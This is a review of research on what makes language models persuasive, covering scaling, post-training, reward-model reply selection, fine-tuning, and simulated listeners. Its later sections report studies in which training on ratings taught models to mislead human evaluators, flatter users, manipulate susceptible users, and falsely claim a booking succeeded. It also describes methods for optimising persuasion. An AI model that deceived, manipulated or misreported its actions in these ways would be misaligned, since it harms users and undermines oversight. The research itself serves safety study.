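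The largest models already had perfect task-completion scores, so the researchers concluded that the persuasiveness of single messages was close to a ceiling. That conclusion depends on task completion explaining the effect of size, and the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. The researchers had not registered the analysis in advance. Larger models also improve at many things at once, so it is hard to tell from 24 models which improvement mattered. Even if the explanation is right, size still made models more persuasive, by making them able to do what they were asked.

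The conversation study showed no such ceiling, and the straight line held up to 405 billion parameters. Staying coherent and relevant is harder for seven turns than for 200 words, so the gains from doing so may level off only in larger models. Task completion could still explain part of the slope among the smallest models. The half-billion-parameter Qwen, which one in ten people gave up on, barely changed opinions. If much of the slope comes from small models becoming able to hold a sensible conversation, there is less reason to expect the same gain from enlarging a model that already does this perfectly.

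### Two releases of GPT-4o

Study 3 tested two releases of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, which Hackenburg and colleagues treated as equal in size. The older release moved opinion by 8.62 points and the newer one by 11.76. The newer release was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 (10.51 points) and Grok-3 (9.05 points), although the researchers estimated that GPT-4.5 had used about 5 times as much compute and Grok-3 about 12 times as much.

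Subtracting the two GPT-4o effects gives 3.14 points, but the researchers' head-to-head test gave 3.50, and this is the figure they use. To express it as an amount of compute, divide it by the overall slope:

3.50 ÷ 1.59 ≈ 2.2 tenfold steps, and 10^2.2 ≈ 160.

By this estimate, OpenAI would have needed about 160 times as much compute to get the same 3.50-point gain from size alone. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the gain is larger than they predict from a hundredfold increase in compute. They conclude that advances in persuasiveness at the frontier are more likely to come from new post-training than from larger models.

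The figure of 160 is very sensitive to its inputs, because small changes in the slope produce large changes in the multiple.

| Gap between releases | Points per tenfold compute | Equivalent increase in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3.50 | 1.59 (all models) | about 160 times |
| 3.14 (simple subtraction) | 1.59 | about 95 times |
| 3.50 | 1.83 (chat-tuned models) | about 80 times |
| 3.50 | 2.13 (top of the interval for all models) | about 45 times |
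| 3.50 | 1.07 (bottom of that interval) | about 1,900 times |

With the slope of 0.32 for the developers' own models, the gap would be equivalent to nearly 11 tenfold increases in computation, which is absurd. The conversion no longer makes sense when the slope is so close to zero. In all the other rows, the gap is equivalent to much more than one tenfold increase.

It is less certain that post-training caused the gap. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the two releases as differing only in their post-training, but nobody outside OpenAI can check this. The equal compute figures don't confirm it, because both are the same estimate for GPT-4o. OpenAI may have continued the text-prediction stage with newer material, or released a somewhat different model under the same name. When it explained the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o more flattering, it listed fresher data among the changes, so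 its updates can include more than new rewards or example conversations.

The comparison is therefore a natural one, since the researchers used a difference that already existed instead of creating one. Participants were assigned to the releases at random, so there is little doubt that the newer one was more persuasive. It is also reasonable to think that most of the gain came from something other than size, because OpenAI kept the model's name and made the change in under eight months. But "post-training" here covers everything OpenAI did to the model in that time. No one else could repeat that work, and the result does not show which changes made the model more persuasive.

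Another problem with comparing 3.50 points to 1.59 is that the first is the largest gain the researchers attribute to a developer's post-training, while the second is an average over many models. Other comparisons show much smaller gains from post-training. In the 2024 study, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that the researchers fine-tuned on just 10,000 public examples was as persuasive as the version that Meta had extensively post-trained. That comparison used single messages and an older model, but it shows that a developer's post-training doesn't always add several points.

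Whether size or post-training matters more also depends on how much each one changes. Across the whole range of chat-tuned models, size accounted for a difference of nearly 7 points, twice the gap between the GPT-4o releases. The argument for post-training is about what a leading company can do next, since another tenfold increase in compute is a huge investment, whereas companies release newly post-trained versions of their models several times a year.

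### Comparing companies from the outside

The most recent large comparison across companies, by Chen and colleagues, has the same limitation. They asked people to rate a policy on a five-point scale and calculated the share who ended up on the chatbot's side. The table gives the increase in that share compared with a control group, in percentage points. These points are not comparable with the ones above, which measure average movement on a scale from 0 to 100.

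| Experiment | Claude | Gemini | GPT | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, immigration | 22.4 | 20.9 | 19.0 | 18.8 |
| August 2025, minimum wage | 15.9 | 14.1 | 11.7 | 12.7 |
| November 2025, immigration | 19.3 | 15.2 | 15.8 | 12.0 |
| November 2025, minimum wage | 16.7 | 13.6 | 14.5 | 10.7 |

The August models were Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4, and the November models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Claude came first in all four rows and Grok came last in three. The standard errors are between 1.1 and 1.4 points in every row except November's immigration figures, where they are much larger. Chance could explain many of the gaps between models ranked next to each other, but not the 6-point gap between Claude and Grok on the minimum wage in November.

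None of the four companies has published the sizes of these models, so they can't be placed on a scaling curve. What is known about their product ranges doesn't suggest that the largest model is the most persuasive. Google sells Flash as a fast, cheap model, yet Flash's estimates were higher than Grok 4's on both issues. Sonnet is in the middle of Anthropic's range, below Opus. Claude's lead carried over from one version to the next, which could be explained equally well by similar post-training at Anthropic or by the two versions having learned from similar text.

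Outsiders can run controlled experiments on closed models, but only by making changes after the company's own training. They can change the instructions. Chen and colleagues did this and found that a prompt to use facts helped Claude but hurt GPT-5. They can also generate several replies and send the best, which in the *Science* study helped commercial models less than open ones. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model through a paid service, and Hackenburg and colleagues used OpenAI's to turn GPT-4o into their reward model. Only the company can remove a stage of its own training to see whether the persuasive effect shrinks.

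### What access to checkpoints would add

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's parameters at some point during training. If a company shared one from the end of each stage, researchers could assign people to them at random and divide up the total effect. Suppose a model goes through supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. Write *E*₀ for the effect of the base model and *E*₁, *E*₂ and *E*₃ for the effects after each stage. Then

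*E*₃ − *E*₀ = (*E*₁ − *E*₀) + (*E*₂ − *E*₁) + (*E*₃ − *E*₂).

The number of parameters normally stays the same across the four versions, so size could not explain any differences between them. Researchers would first have to give the base model some light chat-tuning, such as on the 100,000 UltraChat conversations, so that it could hold a conversation. The first comparison would then be between the company's examples and those ordinary ones. If the data were as noisy as in the *Science* study, researchers would need around 3,700 people in total to detect a 2-point difference between any two of the four versions.

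Comparing checkpoints from each stage of training for both releases of GPT-4o would show where the two diverged. If their base checkpoints already differed, the assumption that only post-training had changed would be wrong. Checkpoints would not show which part of a stage, such as a particular reward, was responsible. To find that out, the company would have to rerun the stage without that part.

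Some outsiders already have part of this access, though for other purposes. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported independent tests of early checkpoints before release. In autumn 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic began admitting outside assessors to their offices.

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, have roughly the same access at Anthropic as the company's own risk assessment teams. That access could well include checkpoints, but it excludes the model architecture, which largely determines the parameter count. METR might therefore be able to compare stages of training without being able to confirm the model's size. Readers of its reports may learn even less. Anthropic's *An update on independent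 evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information as examples of what can be too commercially sensitive to publish.

OpenAI's terms explicitly mention checkpoints. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces its agreements with four organisations, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the details. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, gets selected training checkpoints and some of the training data. METR can sample checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, so it could in principle track how persuasiveness changed during that run, but not what the earlier stages contributed.

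Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions, all about whether models try to subvert human control and whether anyone would notice. METR is looking for misaligned behaviour, and neither organisation is there to study persuasion. Transluce, a research group that will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, comes closest to the subject. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* includes manipulation among the behaviours that those tests should capture, but Transluce will judge the tests rather than measure how each stage of training changes a model's effect on people's opinions.

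Widening the assignments would require OpenAI's agreement. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, calls the present ones "very narrow" in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Unlike the current assessments, a persuasion experiment would also need thousands of members of the public to talk to unreleased versions of a model. OpenAI could host those conversations on its own computers while the assessors assigned participants to checkpoints and analysed the results.

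## Training a model to persuade, and measuring what each training step adds

Researchers outside a company can add a training stage to a copy of a model and measure how its persuasiveness changes, although they cannot remove a stage from the company's own training. In Study 2, Hackenburg and colleagues used this method to test fine-tuning on successful conversations and selecting replies with a reward model. Dalmiere and colleagues tested fine-tuning again in 2026 and followed it with preference optimisation.

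### Imitating conversations that worked

For supervised fine-tuning, Hackenburg and colleagues took examples for the model to imitate from Study 1, which had produced tens of thousands of conversations and measured people's opinions after them. They first dropped the conversations of the six weakest models, which had moved people less on average than a single written message from GPT-4o. For the rest, they predicted each person's final opinion from their initial opinion, the issue, how confident they were, how much they cared about the issue, and characteristics such as age, education and party. They kept the quarter of conversations in which the final opinion exceeded this prediction by the most. This left 10,302 conversations, 9,270 for training and 1,032 for testing.

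The model then learned to write what the successful persuader had written. For each example, training reduces the loss

*L* = −Σ log π(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁).

Here *x* is the prompt and the conversation so far, *y*ₜ is the token at position *t* in the example reply, and π is the probability the model assigns to that token given the ones before it. The sum runs over all the tokens in the reply. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6, so training mostly changes the model where it gave the successful reply's tokens a low probability.

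This loss doesn't include opinions, so the model learns about persuasion only through the choice of training examples, and that choice is very noisy. A person's final opinion may be far above the predicted one because the chatbot argued well, because they answered carelessly the first time, or because they were already changing their mind.

As a rough calculation, suppose conversations differ in real persuasiveness with a standard deviation of 3 points, and everything else affecting the final answer has a standard deviation of 15 points, about the noise in Study 2. The top quarter of conversations would then exceed their predictions by about 19 points on average, but less than 1 of those points would come from better persuasion. Even a model that imitated these conversations perfectly would be less than a point more persuasive than the average conversation in the pool.

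### Choosing between draft replies

To train the reward model, Hackenburg and colleagues took 56,283 conversations from Study 1, including ones that failed to persuade. They cut each one into partial conversations, ending after the first turn, the second turn and so on. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o to predict from a partial conversation how persuasive the whole conversation would be.

They also trained the reward model to predict whether the user would give the latest message a thumbs-up, what the user would write next, and how the user would rate the conversation for enjoyment, learning, strength of argument and empathy. They added these tasks to stop the model from overfitting, which means learning accidental features of its training data that don't hold for new conversations. They did not need the extra predictions to choose replies.

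The researchers then used the reward model in live conversations. Each time a participant sent a message, the persuading model wrote 12 candidate replies in Study 2, or 20 in Study 3. The reward model scored them, and the software sent the highest-scoring reply. In half of the conversations, chosen at random, the reward model also had information about the participant.

Best-of-k selection does not change the weights (parameters) of the model that writes the replies. That model could have written any of the selected replies without help, but it would have sent them less often. Hackenburg and colleagues classify the method as post-training, which is accurate for the reward model but not for the writing model. Copying only the writing model would give someone an ordinary chatbot, because the gain in persuasiveness also requires the reward model and generating a dozen drafts of every reply.

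### What each step added

Study 2 tested both steps on Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. Each model came in four versions, and each participant talked to one randomly assigned version. The table gives the persuasive effects in points, compared with the control group.

| Version | Llama 8B | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat-tuning only | 5.93 | 7.64 |
| Fine-tuned on persuasive conversations | 6.72 | 7.81 |
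| Reward-model selection | 8.97 | 9.76 |
| Both | 9.07 | 9.93 |

Averaged over the two models, reward-model selection added 2.32 points (95% interval 1.89 to 2.75). Fine-tuning had no significant effect, adding 0.26 points (95% interval −0.17 to 0.69). Selection worked about as well on drafts from the fine-tuned models as on drafts from the ordinary ones, with no significant interaction between selection and fine-tuning.

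The estimate for fine-tuning is probably a little too low, because the fine-tuned versions had no assigned strategy. In Study 2, the eight sets of instructions were on average about 0.46 points more persuasive than the plain instruction to persuade. If such instructions would have helped the fine-tuned versions by a similar amount, the effect of fine-tuning with equal instructions would be nearer 0.7 points. This problem doesn't affect the estimate for reward-model selection, because the versions with and without it had the same instructions.

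The small model gained more from fine-tuning (0.79 points) than the large one (0.17), possibly because many of the examples came from models much stronger than an 8-billion-parameter Llama. But chance could easily produce a difference of this size.

Selection also raised the number of factual claims per conversation by 1.15 and lowered the share rated accurate by 2.2 percentage points.

### Where the "51%" comes from

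The abstract of the *Science* paper reports that post-training boosted persuasiveness "by as much as 51%". This matches the effect of reward-model selection on the 8-billion-parameter Llama:

(8.97 − 5.93) ÷ 5.93 ≈ 0.51.

It is close to the largest figure that the experiment could supply. Other comparisons give smaller percentages.

| Comparison, with and without reward-model selection | Gain in points | Gain in percent |
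|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, ordinary version | 3.04 | 51% |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned version | 2.35 | 35% |
| Llama 405B, ordinary version | 2.12 | 28% |
| Both Llamas, average | 2.32 | 32% |
| Commercial models, average | 0.63 | 6% |

The 8-billion-parameter model's percentage gain stands out partly because the model started from a lower base, which makes each added point a larger percentage. Its gain in points was also the largest, but its lead over the other models could be due to chance. The average of 32% is a better estimate of the method's effect on open models.

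The average gain from reward-model selection on the open models was 2.32 points, almost the same as the average gain of 2.29 points from the best instructions. The abstract's figures, 51% for post-training and 27% for prompting, make post-training look nearly twice as powerful, but the 27% is an average across many models.

In their preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues also emphasise that the small model rose from about 6 to 9 points, which they say made it "as or more persuasive" than the August 2024 release of GPT-4o. GPT-4o's effect in Study 2 was 8.55 points, so the data support "as persuasive" but can't show that the small model was more persuasive.

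The researchers conclude that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems this way. But the small model in the experiment relied on a fine-tuned GPT-4o to choose every reply, and that GPT-4o was trained on tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. Someone could train an open model to choose replies instead, but they would still need similar data, and the study did not test how well a small reward model would choose.

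### The arithmetic of selection

A simple formula shows what limits best-of-k selection. Suppose that the candidate replies to a message vary in how persuasive they would really be, following a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*. Let *r* be the correlation between the reward model's scores and the candidates' real persuasiveness. The expected gain from sending the top-scoring reply instead of a random one is

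gain = *r* × *σ* × *m*ₖ,

where *m*ₖ is the average height of the largest of *k* random draws from a normal distribution, measured in standard deviations above the mean. With a perfect reward model, *r* is 1 and the gain is *σ* × *m*ₖ. If the scores are unrelated to persuasiveness, *r* is 0 and selection achieves nothing, no matter how many drafts the model writes.

The best of 12 draws is, on average, 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, so *r* × *σ* must have been about 2.32 ÷ 1.63 = 1.42 points for the Llama models. The last column of the table uses this value to estimate the results for other numbers of candidates.

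| Candidates (*k*) | *m*ₖ | Estimated gain for the Llama models |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 1.63 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.6 |

Extra candidates soon add too little to justify generating them. Going from 12 to 20 requires two-thirds more drafts for a 15% larger gain, and doubling the 12-candidate gain would take more than 1,000 candidates. The gains in the last two rows may be too high, because they are calculated as if the reward model ranked very unusual replies as accurately as ordinary ones. With 1,000 candidates, the top-scoring reply may well owe its score to a mistake in the reward model.

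The calculation treats a conversation as one choice, but the system chose a reply at every turn. If the gains from separate replies add up over a 7-turn conversation, *r* × *σ* is about 0.2 points per reply. The reward model can therefore produce the overall gain by repeatedly picking slightly better replies.

Hackenburg and colleagues think their result is probably a lower bound on what reward models can do, because all the candidates for a given reply were written under the same instructions, which limited how much they could differ. Candidates written under several strategies would vary more, raising *σ*, and the reward model could also learn to choose the strategy that suited that point in the conversation.

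### Why commercial models gained less

The researchers also applied the reward model to commercial models.

| Model | Candidates | Without selection | With selection | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 12 | 8.38 | 8.09 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 12 | 8.55 | 8.40 | −0.15 |
| GPT-4.5 | 12 | 11.44 | 11.50 | +0.06 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 20 | 8.62 | 8.89 | +0.27 |
| Grok-3 | 20 | 9.05 | 9.66 | +0.61 |
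| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 20 | 11.76 | 12.74 | +0.98 |
| GPT-4.5 | 20 | 10.51 | 11.78 | +1.27 |

The three tests with 12 candidates, in Study 2, gave an average change of −0.08 points, with an interval from −1.05 to 0.88. The tests with 20 candidates, in Study 3, gave +0.80. By the formula, a gain of 0.80 with 20 candidates corresponds to about 0.70 with 12, which is within Study 2's interval. Study 2 had too few conversations with commercial models to detect a gain of that size, so the difference between the studies does not show that selection needs 20 candidates to work. Combining the two studies gives 0.63 points, with an interval from 0.21 to 1.05.

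The commercial models in Study 3 had more candidates than the Llamas but gained less, so *r* × *σ* must have been smaller for them. It comes to 0.80 ÷ 1.87 = 0.43 points, less than a third of the value for the Llamas. Either the commercial models' replies differed less in persuasiveness or the reward model was worse at ranking them.

Hackenburg and colleagues tentatively suggest that replies from the company-trained models differed less from one another than replies from the lightly trained Llamas. Companies train their models heavily on judgements of quality, which makes highly rated kinds of reply more likely and other kinds rarer. Twelve drafts from such a model may all give much the same answer. The Llamas would produce a wider mixture of good and bad replies for the reward model to choose from.

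The other possibility is that the reward model was worse at judging the newer models' replies, but there is weak evidence against this. The reward model was trained on more conversations with the August 2024 release of GPT-4o than with any other model, yet it made that release only slightly more persuasive. It added the most persuasiveness to GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 release of GPT-4o, neither of which appeared in its training data. Those two were also the most persuasive models to begin with, so the small gains elsewhere don't seem to reflect a limit on how far people can be persuaded.

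A better test would be to make a commercial model write more varied drafts, for example by having it pick each token more randomly, and see whether selection then adds more. Comparing the spread of the reward model's scores for each model would not settle the question, because the scores could be close together either when the replies are equally persuasive or when the reward model can't tell them apart.

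### Learning from pairs of arguments

Preference optimisation, unlike best-of-k selection, changes the weights of the writing model itself. Dalmiere and colleagues used a version called identity preference optimisation (IPO). For each pair, define

*h* = log [π(*y*ᵥᵥ | *x*) ÷ π₀(*y*ᵥᵥ | *x*)] − log [π(*y*ₗ | *x*) ÷ π₀(*y*ₗ | *x*)].

Here *x* is the request, *y*ᵥᵥ the winning text and *y*ₗ the losing one. π is the probability that the model being trained gives to a text, and π₀ is the probability that a frozen copy from before this stage gives to it. So *h* measures how far training has raised the winner's probability relative to the loser's. The loss is

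*L* = average of (*h* − 1 ÷ 2τ)².

The two copies start out identical, so *h* is 0. Training then pushes *h* towards the target of 1 ÷ 2τ, where τ is a number the researchers choose. If τ is 0.5, the target is 1, and the loss for a pair is lowest when the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's has grown by a factor of about 2.7. A smaller τ sets a higher target and lets the model move further from where it began. Because the difference is squared, going past the target also increases the loss. This limits how much the model can change in response to any one pair, which is useful if some of the winners won by luck.

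The pairs came from Anthropic's 2024 study of written arguments. Dalmiere and colleagues paired arguments about the same claim if the changes in their readers' ratings differed by more than 2 points on the study's 7-point scale. Since the two arguments had different readers, some of these gaps will reflect the readers rather than the writing. The same kind of noise affects the selection of successful conversations for fine-tuning.

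### An experiment that favoured fine-tuning

Dalmiere and colleagues began with an 8-billion-parameter Llama that they had trained on web pages about conspiracy theories. They fine-tuned it on the arguments in Anthropic's data, then applied preference optimisation to the result. They assigned 835 Americans to texts from one of these three versions, texts from GPT-4, or control texts, which were single sentences that stated a claim without arguing for it. Each person read about ten issues, such as statehood for Puerto Rico and whether to keep the penny, and rated their agreement with the claim before and after each text.

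| Source of the texts | People | Average change in agreement | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentence | 156 | 0.056 | 0.153 |
| Conspiracy-trained model | 164 | 0.103 | 0.251 |
| The same, plus persuasive fine-tuning | 175 | 0.178 | 0.257 |
| The same, plus preference optimisation | 176 | 0.185 | 0.247 |
| GPT-4 | 164 | 0.055 | 0.202 |

These changes are not on the 0–100 scale, so the researchers also report Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Persuasive fine-tuning had a significant effect (*d* = 0.30). Preference optimisation added almost nothing to it (*d* = 0.03).

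The second result is very uncertain. With about 175 people in each group, the 95% interval for the 0.03 estimate runs from roughly −0.18 to 0.24, so preference optimisation could have added most of what fine-tuning did without the experiment detecting it. The researchers note that a non-significant difference does not establish that two models are equally persuasive.

The study was also a weak test of preference optimisation. The preference pairs came from the same arguments that the model had just learned to imitate, so the only new information was which argument in each pair had done better. The researchers chose the training settings by having another language model check the output for coherence, so they never tuned this stage for persuasion.

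Dalmiere and colleagues describe a much larger set of pairs from a 2024 project by Singh and others. It contains 1.57 million pairs of similar tweets by the same author, where one tweet in each pair received many more likes than the other. But likes measure popularity, and a tweet can be popular because its readers already agree with it.

### Why the two fine-tuning results may differ

In the UK study, fine-tuning on 9,270 successful conversations added 0.26 points, which was not a significant increase, but fine-tuning on written arguments had a clear effect in the American study. The results may not conflict, because the experiments were designed to answer different questions.

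The most important difference is what each group compared the fine-tuned model with. Hackenburg and colleagues started with models that could already hold an ordinary conversation and argue for a position. Dalmiere and colleagues started with a Llama model that had just been trained to imitate conspiracy websites. Their fine-tuning may have made the model more persuasive than the original Llama, or it may only have repaired damage from that earlier training. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because no participants read texts from the original Llama.

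The training examples also differed. Dalmiere and colleagues fine-tuned on Anthropic's arguments without selecting the ones that had worked best. From these, the model could mainly learn how to write a short argument for a claim. Learning this greatly improves a model that had been imitating web pages, but a Llama with ordinary chat-tuning can already write such arguments. This fits the 2024 study of single messages, in which only task completion reliably predicted which models were persuasive.

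Participants in the American study read texts and could not reply. Fine-tuning might teach a model to write a better opening argument without helping it answer objections over seven turns. It would then help more with static texts than with conversations. This is a guess, because neither study tested the same fine-tuned model in both formats.

The effect sizes are also hard to compare, because Dalmiere and colleagues averaged each person's changes over ten issues before calculating the standard deviation. Averaging removes much of the noise, which makes *d* larger for the same shift in opinion. In Study 2, where each person discussed one issue, the 2.32 points from reward-model selection come to a *d* of about 0.15. The difference between 0.30 and 0.15 is therefore not evidence that fine-tuning on arguments works twice as well as a reward model.

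The American result also deserves less trust for two reasons. First, the researchers did not preregister the study. They call this an oversight and say they had fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance. Second, GPT-4's texts had no more effect than a single neutral sentence, even though the researchers had asked it to be persuasive and given it information about each reader. In the UK study, a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinion by about 6 points, so the lack of effect in the American study may reflect something unusual about its texts or procedure.

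One follow-up analysis is also puzzling. It estimates that persuasive fine-tuning helped most with people who initially disagreed, which is plausible. But for people with a typical initial opinion, it puts the preference-optimised model 0.121 below the fine-tuned one, although the averages for the two groups were almost identical. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

The UK result is therefore the better guide for an ordinary chat model that already argues competently. It comes from a preregistered experiment with more than 19,000 conversations and suggests that imitating successful conversations adds at most a point or so. The American study is better evidence that fine-tuning can help a model that argues badly to argue reasonably well.

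### Practising on simulated listeners

Selection with a reward model and training on fixed examples both depend on data from people. Reinforcement learning needs even more feedback, because the model keeps writing new replies. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) got this feedback from a simulated listener instead of people.

The training exercise is based on Bayesian persuasion, a theory from economics. A sender who knows something decides what to reveal to a receiver, who revises their beliefs in proportion to the evidence and then acts. The sender can often do better by revealing only part of what they know than by revealing all or none of it. Here, the sender is the model learning to persuade, and the receiver is a language model that chooses a stance on a claim. The claims come from debating websites, Anthropic's 2024 data and a Reddit forum where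 people invite others to change their minds.

After each exchange, the persuader gets the reward

reward = *v*(*a*) − *v*₀,

where *v*(*a*) is a score for the listener's final stance, higher the closer it is to the persuader's side, and *v*₀ is the score expected from the listener's initial belief. Training makes messages that earn high rewards more likely. The listener's weights stay fixed throughout, so any increase in reward must come from changes in the persuader.

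Cheng and You used this method to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to persuade its simulated listener about as well as much larger models did. The improvement carried over to listeners built from other language models, so the persuader had learned more than one listener's quirks.

This shows that reinforcement learning can make a small model better at persuading language models. We don't know whether it also makes the model better at persuading people, because the study did not measure whether the model changed anyone's opinion. The researchers recruited 45 people, but only to read 149 transcripts and judge whether the simulated listener had changed its stance in a reasonable direction and by a reasonable amount. On average, they judged that it had.

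That check is also limited because the persuader in those transcripts was DeepSeek-R1, a large model that had not trained against the listener. Reinforcement learning trains a persuader to produce whatever earns the reward, including messages to which the listener overreacts. So a listener that responds sensibly to ordinary arguments can still have weaknesses that only a persuader trained against it would find.

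Moore and colleagues found that repetition alone moved two of the simulated listeners they tested further than GPT-5's real arguments did. A model trained against either listener could learn to rely on repetition. Even if it also persuaded other simulated listeners, it could still be relying on repetition, because language models may share this weakness.

To test whether the training works on people, researchers would have to randomly assign participants to talk with the small model from either before or after training. Detecting a 2-point difference would take about 920 people in each group, far fewer than the tens of thousands whose conversations went into the reward model. Simulated listeners could therefore still make training much cheaper, even if the final test requires people.

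## Testing whether ordinary training makes models more influential by accident

Most developers train their models for goals other than persuasion, such as writing replies that people rate highly, sounding friendly, or keeping users coming back. Training for any of these could make a model more influential as a side effect, for instance if people give high ratings to arguments that merely sound convincing.

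Researchers test this by keeping a copy of a model, putting the original through one more stage of training, and giving both versions the same task. Any difference between them comes from the added stage, but it may not come from the approval or warmth which that stage rewarded, because almost any further training changes a model. To separate the two effects, researchers need a comparison arm, which is a third version given the same amount of training on similar material but without the reward for approval or warmth.

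Studies also differ in the outcome they measure. Some measure whether people approve of the model's answer, and some measure only what the model writes. Only those that measure what people believe afterwards test persuasion in the strict sense.

### Training on human ratings

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns from people's ratings and then scores the language model's replies. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes wrong answers more convincing.

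In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on ratings of arguments about such questions, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. In the second task, a similar-sized model wrote short programs and was rewarded when they passed the two easiest tests, which imitated how human evaluators checked code.

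The researchers then had 35 people judge the story answers, with three minutes and the story in front of them. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. Nobody knew which version of the model had produced the answer. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that people accepted as right.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | False positives before RLHF | After RLHF |
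|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved. Wen and colleagues call their measure human approval, but on the story questions it is close to a measure of belief, because evaluators had to say which answer was right and how sure they were. They also calculated false positives only on questions that both versions got wrong. Each question had two possible answers, so both versions were arguing for the same wrong one, and the 24-point rise in false positives shows how much better the trained version was at convincing people of it. Still, it is much easier to change someone's mind about a detail in an unfamiliar story than about a political opinion.

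Wen and colleagues also trained a comparison version with the same method but rewarded it only for correct answers. They tested it on 160 of the questions. Its correctness rose, and its false positive rate rose much less. Reinforcement learning alone therefore doesn't explain the result.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll give a different reason to doubt it. They found that the training software cut each story off after 482 tokens, although the average story had about 5,000. When they used GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models never received the story. Under these conditions, a model can learn to sound convincing but has no way to learn which answers are correct.

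Chandna and colleagues reran the story task with the general reward model. They gave both models the full text, switched to a newer Llama that could handle it, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, but had stayed near 50% in the original study. When they truncated the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy barely rose above chance. The missing text therefore explains most of the original model's failure to improve. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design, because human evaluators often lack full information too, but their paper doesn't mention it.

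Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations, so those measurements still stand. Evaluators did accept more wrong answers from the trained model. But the cause is RLHF in which neither the model nor its reward model could check the facts, not RLHF in general. Nobody has tested whether the repaired model, which is wrong less often, is also more convincing when it is wrong. In the programming experiment, the software cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, and nobody has rerun that experiment without the cuts either.

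### Training on users' thumbs-up

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback can reward a model for misleading people, and think the danger is clearer when the feedback comes from users. A user's messages often reveal a good deal about the person who will rate the reply, whereas a model usually has little information about a paid rater.

Carroll had already studied that case as a joint lead author of *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers started with a safety-trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Other language models simulated its users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then trained Llama on these ratings and repeated the cycle.

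Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage drug use in users who wanted encouragement, to agree with extreme political views, and to claim that it had booked a ticket when the booking had failed. The researchers then changed the therapy-like conversations so that only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify these users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving the rest appropriate advice.

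This targeting partly makes up for the lack of a neutrally trained version. If further training had simply damaged the model, its advice should have become worse for everyone, so the difference between the two groups of users must come from what each group rewarded.

Two safeguards worked poorly. Mixing in ordinary safety data helped little, even when it made up 75% of the training material. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking at all, for example by questioning the weather at their destination. Scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language changed little, and not at all when only 2% of the users were susceptible. The same problems appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

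These results cover only the model's behaviour. The researchers wrote the rules by which the simulated users gave approval, so the experiment shows what training will teach a model to do if such users exist. It doesn't show how common such users are or whether the replies would change what a real person believes or does. The closest real case is the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flattering, and thumbs-up ratings are only a suspected cause of that change.

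### Training for warmth

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested friendliness instead of approval. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them, even when they are wrong. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style with the same content. They fine-tuned five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and compared each with its original version on factual questions.

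Warm models' error rates were higher than the original models' on all four sets of questions, by 4.9 to 8.6 points and by 7.4 on average. The abstract's figure of 10 to 30 points is well above these averages. The gap was 11 points when the question came with a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" for the capital of France. Extra agreement with the user accounts for only about 4 of those points, since the rest of the gap was there without the false belief. When the user expressed sadness, the gap was 11.9 points.

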